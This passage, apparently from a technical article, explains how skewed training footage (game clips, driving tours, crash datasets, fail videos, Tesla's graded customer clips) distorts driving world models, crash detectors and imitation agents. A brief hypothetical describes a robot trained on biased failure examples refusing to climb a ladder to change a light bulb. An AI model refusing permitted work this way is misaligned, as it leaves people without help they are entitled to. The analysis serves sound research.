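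General Intuition may soon have the data to test properly whether training on saved clips makes an agent take more risks. It has launched Nerve, a platform that pays people for work in games, in simulations and with remotely operated robots. If Nerve records whole sessions, the lab could train one clone on them and another on saved clips of the same games, then compare the two.

Medal is also better placed than a video site to estimate the selection function, because its app runs during play that nobody saves. With players' consent, it could count how often they step out from behind a wall without saving the footage. Automatic clipping would make some of the rates easier to calculate. Medal already saves clips when certain game events occur, and if a rule saves every goal, w is known for goals. But Medal also plans to train models on the moments people choose to clip, then use those models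 to clip every game automatically. The models would learn these players' preference for dramatic moments and apply it to the games of people who never save clips themselves.

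## Driving videos that almost always end safely

Medal's clips over-represent eventful moments. Large collections of driving video tend to have the opposite skew, because almost nothing goes wrong in them. *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such collection, OpenDV-2K, which contains 2,059 hours of driving filmed through the windscreen. Of these, 1,747 hours came from YouTube and the rest from seven public research datasets.

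The researchers searched YouTube for driving tours, in which people film their trips through cities or scenery. They picked 43 uploaders who consistently posted good footage, then filtered the videos by resolution, frame rate and how often the picture cut to another scene, which left 2,139 videos. They cut the first 90 seconds and the last 30 seconds from most of these to remove channel introductions and reminders to subscribe.

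These choices favour uneventful driving. An uploader who crashed halfway through a tour would probably post the crash as a different kind of video or not post it, and cutting the last 30 seconds would remove a crash that ended the trip. The researchers estimate that the car goes straight ahead in 81% of the footage and turns left or right in less than 4%. They say the videos include safety-critical cases, but the special cases they show are scenes like dark tunnels, crowded junctions at night and raindrops on the lens.

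Yet crashes are so rare that even a fair sample of this size would probably contain none. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1,747 hours of driving covers about 52,000 miles, less than a seventh of the distance that American drivers covered per crash in Gordon and Van Durme's figures.

The more serious gap is that the footage seldom shows the results of driving badly. If a hundred pedestrians step into the road in these videos and the drivers brake every time, the footage correctly shows that such moments usually end safely. But it has no example of what happens if the car keeps going, which a planner needs to evaluate that option.

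### From predicting video to choosing a path

Yang and colleagues used the dataset to train GenAD, a model that generates the next few seconds of a drive from two frames and a short text description. They argue that a model learns from this task both how the world works and how to manoeuvre safely. GenAD is therefore partly a driver as well as a simulator, and they could turn its internal features into a planned path by adding a very small network.

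A planner needs a model that predicts what will happen if the car follows a proposed path. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Vista*, built one from Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose video generator, in two phases. They first trained it on about 1,735 hours of the YouTube footage. At each step they added random noise to a real clip and adjusted the network to recover the original, which means reducing

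‖D(noisy clip, starting frames) − real clip‖²

where D is the network's output. Most of a driving video is road, sky and buildings, so they added terms that give extra weight to moving objects and sharp edges. The YouTube videos have no record of the car's path. In the second phase, the researchers therefore added nuScenes, a much smaller research dataset that includes the car's recorded motion, and taught the model to make its video match a given path. Vista makes a prediction by starting from noise and removing it in steps, which produces two and a half seconds of video.

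To choose between several paths, a planner also needs a reward function to score the video for each one. Gao and colleagues proposed a reward that comes from Vista itself. The model predicts several futures for the same path, and the reward is

R = exp(−V)

where V is the average variance between those futures. On a dataset that Vista had never seen, this reward fell as the researchers moved the path further from the one the human driver took.

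But a reward like this mostly measures how familiar a path is, so skewed footage could distort the goal as well as the predictions. An emergency swerve might score badly just because people rarely swerve on driving tours. A crash that the model confidently predicted would score well because the formula doesn't penalize crashes.

### Half a second before impact

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether driving world models can predict an imminent crash. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the car with the camera had an accident. They gave each model a single frame and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before impact. The researchers judged by eye whether each generated video showed a collision,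 with the models' names hidden and the videos in random order.

They tested Vista and a similar model called GEM (Hassan, Stapf et al., 2024), along with their own "neutral world model", which they had trained on nuScenes and a dataset of dashcam accident videos. Crash clips made up 41% of its training samples, and the training gave extra weight to the parts of the picture that contain other road users.

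| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accidents, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Calm clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Calm clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM avoided the real collisions in several ways. Most often, the camera car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common pattern, the other vehicle matched the car's speed so that the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the other avoided collisions, the other vehicle changed its speed or direction, or disappeared. In one of the real accidents, a van crossed the car's path. Vista made the van disappear, and GEM stopped the car.

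The models may leave the specified path because ordinary footage is ambiguous. Careful drivers nearly always take a path that suits the scene, so a model can often predict the video well without making much use of the path it was given. When that path leads to a crash, following it would produce a different video from driving carefully, and Vista and GEM often generate the careful driving. The CoinRun agents' training levels were similarly ambiguous. In a related case, MIRA's car tended to boost towards the ball when nobody had commanded it.

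Standard measures of video quality can miss this failure. They compare generated videos with real ones, typically of routine driving, and a video in which the danger goes away can look like routine driving. The three models had broadly similar scores on these measures.

The false alarms matter because a model that predicted crashes everywhere would get a perfect score on the accident videos. The calm clips from the accident dataset were the harder test, since they look like the crash footage that the neutral model was trained on. The neutral model's false-alarm rate of 8% is four clips out of 50, compared with one each for Vista and GEM, so the difference could be chance. But even a 1% rate would be a nuisance in practice, because a car making back-to-back four-second predictions would raise about nine false alarms an hour.

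The study did not include a separate set of close calls that ended safely. Those would be the best test of whether the model can recognise a coming collision or just expects one whenever another vehicle is near.

### The same reward, the opposite choice

The Wisconsin researchers also used the predictions to choose between paths. They did not use Vista's own reward, but scored every predicted video with

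R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

The safety factor S equals 1 if no other road user comes within half a metre of the car during four seconds of imagined driving. If another road user first comes that close after t seconds, S equals t/8. T is higher the longer the car stays at least a metre from all other road users. P measures suitable progress, and C measures comfort. Each term lies between 0 and 1.

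They first tested this on 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives. In each scene, two driving systems had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The planner's choices averaged 0.637 with Vista's predictions and 0.783 with the neutral model's. Always picking the better path would have averaged 0.959. These scores imply that the planner picked the better path in roughly 58–66% of scenes with Vista and 77–82% with the neutral model. Vista's predictions were therefore somewhat useful, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult scenes.

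The other test used recordings from a research van. In six trials, a human drove the van slowly towards a spot where someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a cart. The researchers selected ten frames from each trial, five from before the dummy began to cross and five from when the driver was slowing down for it. For each frame, the planner chose between continuing and braking, and its choice counted as correct if it matched what the human did.

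Before the crossing, the planner was right in all 30 frames with Vista and in 27 with the neutral model. The neutral model's three mistakes were all in the last frame before the dummy moved, when it favoured braking too early. Once the dummy was crossing, the planner chose to brake in all 30 frames with the neutral model, but in 9 with Vista.

In one of the crossing frames, continuing earned a reward of 0.75 and braking earned 0.59 when the planner used Vista's predictions. With the neutral model's predictions and the same reward function and settings, continuing earned 0.06 and braking earned 0.98. A reward of 0.75 is possible only if S is 1, so in the future Vista predicted, the van never came within half a metre of the dummy.

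The planner has a belief error, although someone who saw only its choices might conclude that its goal gave no weight to pedestrians' safety. Raising the penalty for collisions, the usual remedy for a wrong goal, would not help, because the penalty has no effect when the model predicts no collision.

The false belief also affects how the planner measures progress. Before comparing the paths, the planner uses the world model to predict what will happen if the car carries on as it is. If the prediction contains a close approach, P rewards slowing down, and otherwise it rewards moving forward. When the model fails to predict the danger, P therefore rewards driving on instead of penalizing it. The researchers could show that the predictions were at fault by keeping the reward function and replacing the world model.

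Neither model controlled the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, so the planner made its choices from recorded frames.

### How much of the difference comes from crash footage

The study does not establish that the neutral model's results came from having seen crashes, though that is the obvious explanation. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a version of the model trained without accident videos. The researchers did train a version without the extra weight on other road users, but they tested it only on a different task, in which they specified how another vehicle or pedestrian would move and checked whether the video matched. All three models began as Stable Video Diffusion, but they differ in how they take in a path, in resolution and in much of their training.

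The 100 accident videos also came from the same dataset as the neutral model's crash clips. They were different videos, but the model had already learned from similar cameras, roads and accidents. The NAVSIM and van tests are more convincing here because the researchers trained on no data from either. However, the van test had only six trials, all with one van and one dummy, and the ten frames from each trial are not independent.

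Starting from a single frame may have put Vista at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues say a model needs three frames to work out where things are, how fast they are moving and whether they are speeding up. When they gave Vista a path to follow on nuScenes, its average error was 1.559 with one starting frame and 0.835 with three. On another dataset, the extra frames only reduced the error from 1.187 to 1.140.

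The specified path shows how fast the camera car is going, but a single frame often can't show whether the car ahead is moving. In normal traffic the car ahead is usually moving, so it is reasonable to predict that it will stay at a steady distance. This could explain some of the cases in which the gap never closed, but not why vehicles vanished or why the camera car left its path.

GEM's training data included some crashes. Before filtering out poor and repetitive clips, Hassan and colleagues had 3,211 hours of driving video, of which about 20 hours, or 0.6%, came from two accident datasets. That evidently wasn't enough, probably because training barely penalizes a video model for handling crashes badly when they make up so little of its data.

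The neutral model has the opposite imbalance, since 41% of its clips show crashes, far more than in real driving. This should matter little when a collision is obvious, but in ambiguous scenes it could make the model too ready to predict one. Its early braking for the dummy fits that pattern, although that mistake was much less dangerous than Vista's. Even with these reservations, 86% is far above 9% or 12%, and the crash footage is probably the main reason for the difference.

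### Adding unsafe driving from simulators

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the effect of the data, because it compares the same model trained with and without simulated driving. The real footage was about 4 million clips from OpenDV and 85,000 from NAVSIM. The simulated footage was 88,000 clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. A competent program did some of the simulated driving, and a program that chose its steering and speed at random did some. The random program could hit things and leave the road without hurting anyone.

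They also trained a separate reward model on CARLA's driving scores, which penalise collisions, driving too slowly and other faults. They tested the combination on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving systems succeeded and the other failed.

| How the planner chose a path | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always used the first system | 47.7 |
| Always used the second system | 47.2 |
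| Averaged the two systems | 66.8 |
| Used Vista's own reward | 59.2 |
| ReSim without simulated driving | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulated driving | 74.1 |
| Always picked the better path | 94.2 |

The simulated driving added 4.4 points. ReSim was already 10.5 points ahead of Vista without it because its model, training and reward were different. The Wisconsin study used other scenes and real crashes, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that some of the neutral model's lead over Vista could come from something other than crash footage.

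The simulated clips also made ReSim follow ordinary paths more accurately. On real driving from a dataset it had not trained on, its error in following a human driver's path fell from 1.18 to 0.86. This supports the explanation of why Vista and GEM left their specified paths. When a driver steers at random, the scene gives no clue to where the car will go, so the model has to use the path. The simulated clips were only about 2% of the collection, but they included exact records of the car's motion. The motion in GEM's accident clips had to be estimated from the video.

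Footage of careful driving still helps when the model acts as the driver. If ReSim gets no path, it generates a video of what a driver would probably do next, and a second network works out the path from that video. This method scored 86.6 on NAVSIM's standard planning test, compared with 84.6 for the best earlier planner based on a world model. Random steering would be a bad example to copy, so companies that train models to imitate human drivers have good reason to choose careful ones. A developer may therefore want footage of safe driving to train the policy and unsafe driving to train the simulator.

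*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines driving failures and expert labels in one dataset. Half-trained driving agents and scripted disturbances cause failures in a simulator, and the simulation continues after each failure until the consequences are clear. An expert driving program labels every moment with the action it would have taken and how promising the situation was. The world model learns what the mistakes lead to, while the part of the system that imitates driving learns only the expert's actions. A dashcam video of a crash has no such labels, so a behavioural clone trained on it would learn to repeat the mistake.

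SAFER also addresses a planner's tendency to pick actions that the world model overrates, which arises because the planner picks the action with the highest predicted value. This problem gets worse as the planner considers more options. The neutral model missed 14% of collisions half a second before impact. If a planner considered twenty dangerous paths and the model's errors were independent, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one looked safe. The planner would take that path if it also seemed faster than the safe ones. The tests in the Wisconsin study and *ReSim* offered only two paths at a time, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

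Qu and colleagues make the planner subtract a penalty based on the predicted chance of a collision, and train that prediction so that harder braking never raises it. They also keep updating the world model as the planner drives, to correct errors the planner has run into. In CARLA, the system completed 95% of its routes on average, more than any method they compared it with. It has driven only in simulators, though, and in CARLA it had a bird's-eye view taken directly from the simulator's data, which a real car wouldn't have.

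## Videos of crashes and mishaps

Driving tours leave out nearly all crashes, but some video collections consist almost entirely of them. Drivers post dashcam footage of their accidents because it is dramatic, and some YouTube channels are devoted to clips of people falling over. Developers want this footage because a car should recognise a coming collision and a household robot should recognise how trays get dropped. But a detector trained on it can predict accidents far too often, and an agent trained to imitate it can learn to reproduce the accidents.

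### Where the crash videos come from

The neutral world model in the Wisconsin study learned about crashes from the MM-AU dataset. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, assembled its 11,727 videos from four earlier datasets and from sites such as YouTube and the Chinese platforms Bilibili and Tencent. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that every video shows an accident, so the only calm driving in MM-AU comes before or after one.

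Other datasets mix crashes with ordinary driving. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (2020) introduced the Car Crash Dataset, which combines 1,500 crash clips from YouTube with 3,000 clips of normal driving from BDD100K, a separate research collection. A third of the combined clips therefore show crashes.

Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, describe a dataset from Nexar's dashcams, which save a recording when the driver brakes hard or accelerates suddenly, so it did not depend on anyone posting a video. Annotators went through hundreds of thousands of these recordings, and the final 1,500 consist of 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving. The annotators' rules also restricted the events to those involving cars or trucks at the front of the filming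 car, so the dataset has no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

Dashcam videos often show accidents that don't involve the filming car. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) re-labelled samples from three older benchmarks and found that the filming car had no part in 92% of the accidents in the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), 43.8% in DoTA and 40.5% in DADA-2000. The researchers work for Nexar, whose own dataset has only accidents and near misses that involve the filming car, but they published their labels so that others can check them. MM-AU draws on both DoTA and DADA-2000, so it probably also contains many accidents that don't involve the filming car. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to assign blame in a dataset built from MM-AU, and the model gave the filming car the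 larger share in 52% of cases. This figure is a poor measure of how often the filming car was involved, because drivers can be in accidents they didn't cause.

A detector trained on labels that count any visible crash learns to raise an alarm for a collision two lanes away, even though the driver only wanted warnings about their own car. A planner that used the detector's score as a penalty would have a misspecified goal, and might make the car brake hard for a crash that didn't threaten it. Adding more videos with the same labels would not fix this.

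### A detector that expects too many crashes

When half the clips in a detector's training data show crashes, the detector learns that crashes are common. Suppose such a detector catches 90% of crashes and raises a false alarm on 5% of other clips.

In *VZCrash*, Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues (2026) collected 735,000 harsh-driving events, such as hard braking, from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours. Only 143 were confirmed crashes, a base rate of about one in 5,140 events.

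| | Balanced test | Real events |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 500 | 143 |
| Other events | 500 | 734,857 |
| Crashes caught | 450 | 129 |
| False alarms | 25 | 36,743 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 0.35% |

The detector is equally good at telling crashes from other events in both columns, but in real traffic about 285 of its alarms are false for every one that is right. Its stated probabilities are wrong too, and a developer can correct them with

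real odds = odds from balanced training × (crashes / other events)

If a detector assigns a crash a probability of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 143/734,857 lowers the probability to about 0.4%. This correction subtracts 8.5 from the log-odds. It is the log w term again, since a balanced dataset is about 5,139 times as likely to include a given crash as any other given event.

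The correction is easy, but the detector's original estimate must be 99.98% for the corrected probability of a crash to reach 50%. A balanced test can't show whether estimates that high are accurate. Nexar's test has 672 clips of normal driving, and a detector that raised one false alarm per 5,139 such clips would most likely raise none.

Enough data can bring false alarms down to a tolerable level. Bianconcini and colleagues trained detectors on accelerometer readings and set them to catch 108 of the 143 crashes. One detector raised 561 false alarms when trained on 1% of the data, but 10 when trained on all of it. Its task was easier than a dashcam's because it recognised impacts that had already happened. The researchers reviewed only the 1,000 most suspicious events, so the total of 143 leaves out any crash that all their models missed.

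Nexar reduced the share of collisions and near misses in its training videos from half to 13.5%. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, ran their earlier detector over millions of unlabelled drives, had people check the clips it rated as risky, and kept its confident false alarms as examples of safe driving. The false-alarm rate on the balanced test fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, although the researchers had also collected over four times as many videos and changed the training method. Choosing clips this way tends to miss dangers the old detector did not recognise, so the researchers searched separately for rare situations, such as animals crossing the road.

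Overestimating the crash rate is a belief error, and it would make a planner brake for dangers that weren't there. Needless braking can itself cause accidents.

The proportions in a test can make a poor detector look good as well. Researchers often report average precision, which combines how many accidents a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of accidents in the test. Goldshmidt and colleagues' 2025 results for UString, the detector published with the Car Crash Dataset, illustrate the problem:

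| Test set | Share of clips with an accident or near miss | Average precision | Chance of ranking such a clip above a calm one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoTA | 89% | 90% | 54% |
| DADA-2000 | 66% | 69% | 57% |
| Nexar | 50% | 48% | 48% |

A score of 90% on DoTA sounds excellent, but guessing would have earned 89%.

### Recognising the footage instead of the danger

UString had an average precision of 99.5% on the Car Crash Dataset, where guessing would score about 33%. On DAD, which has a similar share of accidents, its average precision was 53.7%.

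*VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) attributes such near-perfect scores to differences in picture quality. The crashes in the Car Crash Dataset are mostly low-quality YouTube clips, whereas the normal driving from BDD100K is high-quality video, so a detector can separate the two without learning anything about danger.

Warning times support their explanation. *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021) reports a detector with an average precision of 99.6% on the same dataset and an average warning of 4.87 seconds. The clips last only five seconds, so the detector must usually have raised the alarm almost immediately. When Nexar asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to mark when they would react to a coming collision, the median was 1.7 seconds before impact. Since few accidents are visible nearly five seconds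 ahead, the detector may have been responding to poor picture quality, which is visible from the first frame.

The accidents in the Car Crash Dataset may also be easier to predict than those in DAD, most of which happen to other vehicles, sometimes far from the camera. Taking the calm clips from the same videos as the crashes would help separate the two explanations. Goldshmidt and colleagues did this for DoTA and DADA-2000, where UString did little better than guessing. However, UString may have done poorly partly because the footage was unlike its training data.

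Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan now leave out the Car Crash Dataset and take calm clips from earlier in the accident videos. They also keep all clips from one video in either the training set or the test set, so that a detector is never tested on a video it trained on. The Wisconsin researchers made a similar check by testing their model on calm clips from MM-AU. Detectors can learn signs of danger that carry over to other footage. In *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026), a model trained on one large accident collection did well on DADA-2000 without further training, and on Nexar's videos it did only slightly worse than a model trained on them.

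If a detector had learned only to recognise picture quality, it would be useless as a penalty for a self-driving car. Steering and braking don't change the quality of the camera, so every action would get the same penalty. The penalty would not teach the car to avoid crashes, even though the detector had scored 99% on a benchmark.

### Fail videos

Outside driving, the best-known collection of mishaps is Oops!, which has 20,338 clips and over 50 hours of footage. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) built it from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos and described it in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*. They chose these videos because people in most video datasets are competent, which makes it hard to learn the difference between what someone meant to do and what happened.

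The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the moment when each action became unintentional. Three workers marked each video, and videos in which most of them saw no failure were removed. The workers typically agreed to within about half a second. A fourth worker then marked the test videos, which gave the researchers a human score to compare with their models' scores.

The models had to classify one-second clips as showing intentional action, unintentional action or the transition between them, and to find the moment of transition. The best model had first been trained to recognise actions on Kinetics, a large dataset in which people mostly succeed. It classified 64.0% of the clips correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the task was to anticipate a failure 1.5 seconds ahead, its accuracy was only 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

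In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) trained a new model from scratch on Oops!. For each clip, it had to predict whether the failure was still to come, happening or already past. It also had to detect when the researchers had shuffled a video or spliced in part of another. It reached 77.9% on the classification task, helped by a design that could relate distant moments in a video, but people were still better at finding the moment of failure:

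| | Within 1 second | Within a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Model that had learned from Kinetics | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Model trained from scratch on failures | 72.4% | 39.9% |
| Always guessing the middle of the clip | 53.1% | 21.0% |

The last row shows how much the editing reveals about when the mishap happens. People who compile these videos tend to cut each clip so that the mishap comes near the middle, and a model can use that pattern without understanding the action.

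Video models have improved greatly since 2020, and a current one would probably come closer to the human scores. General training on video alone may still not be enough. Goldshmidt and colleagues built their 2025 detector on V-JEPA 2, a general-purpose video model from Meta. When they left that model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, the detector's average precision at predicting collisions was 70.7%. Training the whole model on labelled dashcam clips raised this to 92.8%. Predicting a collision is a different task from judging intention, but both require a model to detect when events depart from someone's plan.

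### What a mishap reveals about a goal

Suppose a video shows a man carrying a cake across a room to a table. He may want to deliver the cake, or he may want to sit down and happen to be holding it. If he arrives safely, both explanations fit. If the cake slides off the plate halfway, a man who wanted to deliver it will probably stop and try to save it, while one who only wanted to sit down is more likely to keep walking. The accident separates two outcomes that normally occur together, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

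Epstein and Vondrick argue that a model needs to see failures to distinguish an action from its goal. To test whether their model had learned anything about goals, they asked workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" They reduced the answers to a subject, verb and object, such as "athlete wins game". Without changing the model, they then trained a simple decoder to predict the goal from clips before the failure and the mishap from clips after it.

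The failure-trained model's first guess was right for 36.3% of the individual words, compared with 30.0% for the Kinetics model. Random features scored 30.4%, so the test is not very sensitive. The failure-trained model got the whole description right on its first guess only 3.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the Kinetics model, and the Kinetics model did better when each had five guesses. The two models also differed in design and in the kind of footage used to train them. These results give some support to learning from failures, but they don't justify the paper's conclusion that failures are crucial.

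In another experiment, Epstein and Vondrick adjusted the model's internal representation of a failed action just enough for the model to classify it as intentional, then ran the decoder again. The correct goal appeared among the decoder's top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often, and the mishap appeared 3.3 points less often. The method treats the goal as the deliberate-looking action most similar to the failure, which is roughly how a viewer guesses what someone was trying to do.

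Much of the evidence of people's goals comes after the mishap, when they try again, apologise or salvage what they can, but posted clips often leave this out. The median clip in the Oops! dataset lasts 7.6 seconds, and Fang and colleagues found that many accidents in the MM-AU dataset continue until the last frame.

### Why a copier needs labels

A behavioural clone benefits from these videos only if someone labels the failures. In the staircase example, a compilation of failed runs would show only jumps, because players posted no failed stair runs. A clone trained on it would jump every time. Cutting each clip at the moment of failure would not help, because the player chose to jump before that.

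Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, proposed an algorithm that learns from both successes and failures. They describe each run by a list of features, such as whether a robot reached the kitchen or came within half a metre of someone, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successes and differ as much as possible from those of the failures. Otherwise, it keeps the policy as random as possible. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, therefore list learning from failed demonstrations among the maximum-entropy methods, which also include the exponential model of choice.

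Each feature gets two weights, which the algorithm adds together. It adjusts the first until the agent matches the successes. The second is

w_fail = (agent's average − failures' average) / λ

where a smaller λ makes the failures count for more. Suppose the robot came too close to someone in every failed run, and the agent currently does so in 40% of its runs. With λ at 0.5, the weight is (0.4 − 1)/0.5, or −1.2, which discourages close passes. If the agent and the failed runs reach the kitchen equally often, that feature gets a weight of zero. The algorithm therefore does not reject everything that happened in a failed run.

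It still needs a fair sample of successes, because it would match a skewed sample just as closely. It also needs correct labels. The title of a fail compilation already labels the clips as failures, but only crudely. Some people in Oops! slip on ice or encounter a swooping bird, and may have done nothing unwise beforehand. More detailed labels can also be wrong. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes an MM-AU video whose label blames a motorcyclist for speeding, although riding the wrong way down the road seems to be the more direct cause.

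The features must capture what went wrong. If the list of features leaves out the robot's distance from people, a run that kept well clear of them and a near collision can look identical. The features can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with failure, especially when the successes and failures come from different sources. Suppose the failures come from compilations of people falling off ladders, and the successes from cooking videos. The algorithm would penalise using a ladder, and a robot asked to change a light bulb might refuse to climb one. This would be a goal error, because the robot could refuse even if it correctly judged the ladder to be safe. As with dashcam videos, the remedy is to take both kinds of example from the same source, which a robotics laboratory can do by keeping its own failed attempts at each task.

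## Tesla: choosing which human drivers to copy

A carmaker can record its customers' driving instead of relying on what people post. Tesla's cars have eight exterior cameras, and the company uses their footage to train Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates but must be supervised by a person in customers' cars. Most trips are too dull to upload, so a fair sample of this footage would avoid the bias of selective posting. It could still teach FSD the wrong goal, because many ordinary drivers speed, or roll through stop signs when the road looks clear. Tesla therefore has to choose whose driving FSD should imitate.

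### The rolling stop

An American all-way stop has a stop sign on every road into the junction, and the law requires each driver to stop completely before going on. In October 2020, Tesla sent a limited group of FSD testers an update that let the car roll through instead. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions for doing so. The car could enter the junction at up to 5.6 miles an hour if the owner had switched the feature on, every road there had a speed limit of 30 or less, visibility was good enough, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it stopped completely.

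After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars by sending them an update that disabled the feature. The company knew of no collisions or injuries that the feature had caused, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But Tesla acknowledged in its recall report that entering an intersection without stopping completely may increase the risk of a collision.

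A crash-free record is weak evidence that rolling stops are safe, because crashes at such low speeds on such quiet roads are rare anyway. Even a million rolling stops without a crash would be consistent with a true rate of three crashes per million. Tesla's conditions also depended on what the car detected, so the rule against entering when a cyclist is nearby does not protect a cyclist the cameras have missed. At 5.6 miles an hour, the car covers 2.5 metres every second. A full stop gives it more time to detect anyone it missed, which is a good reason to require one of both human drivers and software even when they see nobody.

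FSD probably didn't learn the rolling stop from footage. The recall report describes it as a designed function, and at the time FSD chose its path mainly by following hand-written rules. Tesla had made rolling stops an explicit goal, and better data about how people drive would only have shown that they were common.

Incomplete stops came up again a year later. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD test software after NHTSA raised concerns about how the software behaved in four road situations and asked for a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included failing to stop completely, going straight on from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits.

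### What a traffic camera would teach

A fixed traffic camera comes closer to a fair sample of road users than any video site, because it records whoever passes and nobody in the video chose to upload it. *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* (Behbahani, Shiarlis et al., 2018) trained agents on raw video of a traffic intersection from a single ordinary camera. The method first matches points in the picture to points on the ground, then detects the road users, tracks each one over time, and trains agents to imitate the resulting paths.

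Some selection bias remains, since somebody chose which junction to film and the tracking software can lose a cyclist behind a van. But this bias is small compared with the one caused by upload rates in the staircase example. If nine in ten drivers roll through a junction, an accurate imitator trained on this kind of footage will do so nine times in ten.

Whether that is a success depends on what the imitator is for. Behbahani and colleagues wanted models of naturalistic behaviour. A simulator for testing self-driving cars needs simulated drivers who roll through stop signs, because real drivers do, but the same model would be a poor choice to drive the car being tested.

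Representative footage can show only typical driving, which is what most people do in a given situation. Lawful driving is what the traffic code allows, and good driving is what a careful person would want, given everyone's safety and convenience. The three often coincide, but a rolling stop can be typical without being lawful. Swerving across a solid line to avoid a fallen ladder may be good driving even where the law makes no exception for it. Passing a playground at the speed limit is lawful, but it isn't good driving if a ball has just bounced into the road.

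### Five-star driving

When Tesla began training FSD on human behaviour, it selected examples of good driving rather than typical driving. *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Isaacson's (2023) biography of Musk, describes a project led by the engineer Dhaval Shroff to add a neural network that chose the car's path by imitating people. By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Shroff told Isaacson that the result would be better than an average driver "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met this standard. The news site Teslarati linked the project to version 12 of FSD, which Tesla had not yet released.

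This is a sensible way to avoid copying bad drivers, but the standard leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. Uber passengers notice harsh braking and late arrivals, and some may prefer a driver who doesn't stop at an empty junction. An invented example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose Tesla has clips of 1,000 drivers at an empty all-way stop, of whom 100 stop completely, 850 roll through slowly and 50 barely brake. Graders who think like passengers approve 90% of the slow rolls but only 60% of the full stops, and reject the rest of the full stops as jerky or needlessly slow.

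| Clips used for training | Full stops | Slow rolls | Barely braked | How often a clone stops completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 100 | 850 | 50 | 10% |
| Clips that passengers would rate highly | 60 | 765 | 0 | 7% |
| Clips of lawful driving | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The drivers and cameras are the same in every row, yet the clones drive differently. Choosing clips therefore specifies a goal, even though nobody writes down a reward. The log w term in the inferred reward is an unwanted bias when players choose what to upload, but it reflects the company's preferences when a company chooses the clips. The passenger standard lowers the inferred reward for a full stop by about 0.4 relative to a slow roll. The lawful standard sets w to zero for rolling, which rules it out altogether.

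Keeping only lawful clips would create other problems. Shroff showed Musk a demonstration in which the car steered around trash cans and fallen cones, crossing lane lines and breaking some rules as necessary. A strict legal filter would remove the human examples of that manoeuvre. Also, if people make full stops mostly when a police car is in view, a model trained on the filtered clips might learn to stop for police cars. Tesla could correct this by looking for full stops at empty junctions. Its fleet had almost two million cars at the time, so it could probably find many even if they were rare.

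Grading by outcome would not help much, because almost every drive ends safely. A slow roll that raised the risk of a crash from one in a million to two in a million would look fine in nearly every clip. Graders would have to know that the manoeuvre was risky and mark it down even when it went well.

They would also have to work quickly. Isaacson reports that the network didn't work well until Tesla had trained it on at least a million clips, and became really good after 1.5 million. At a minute per clip, grading all 1.5 million by hand would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Isaacson doesn't say how closely the graders agreed or what instructions they had for stop signs.

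### Miles between interventions

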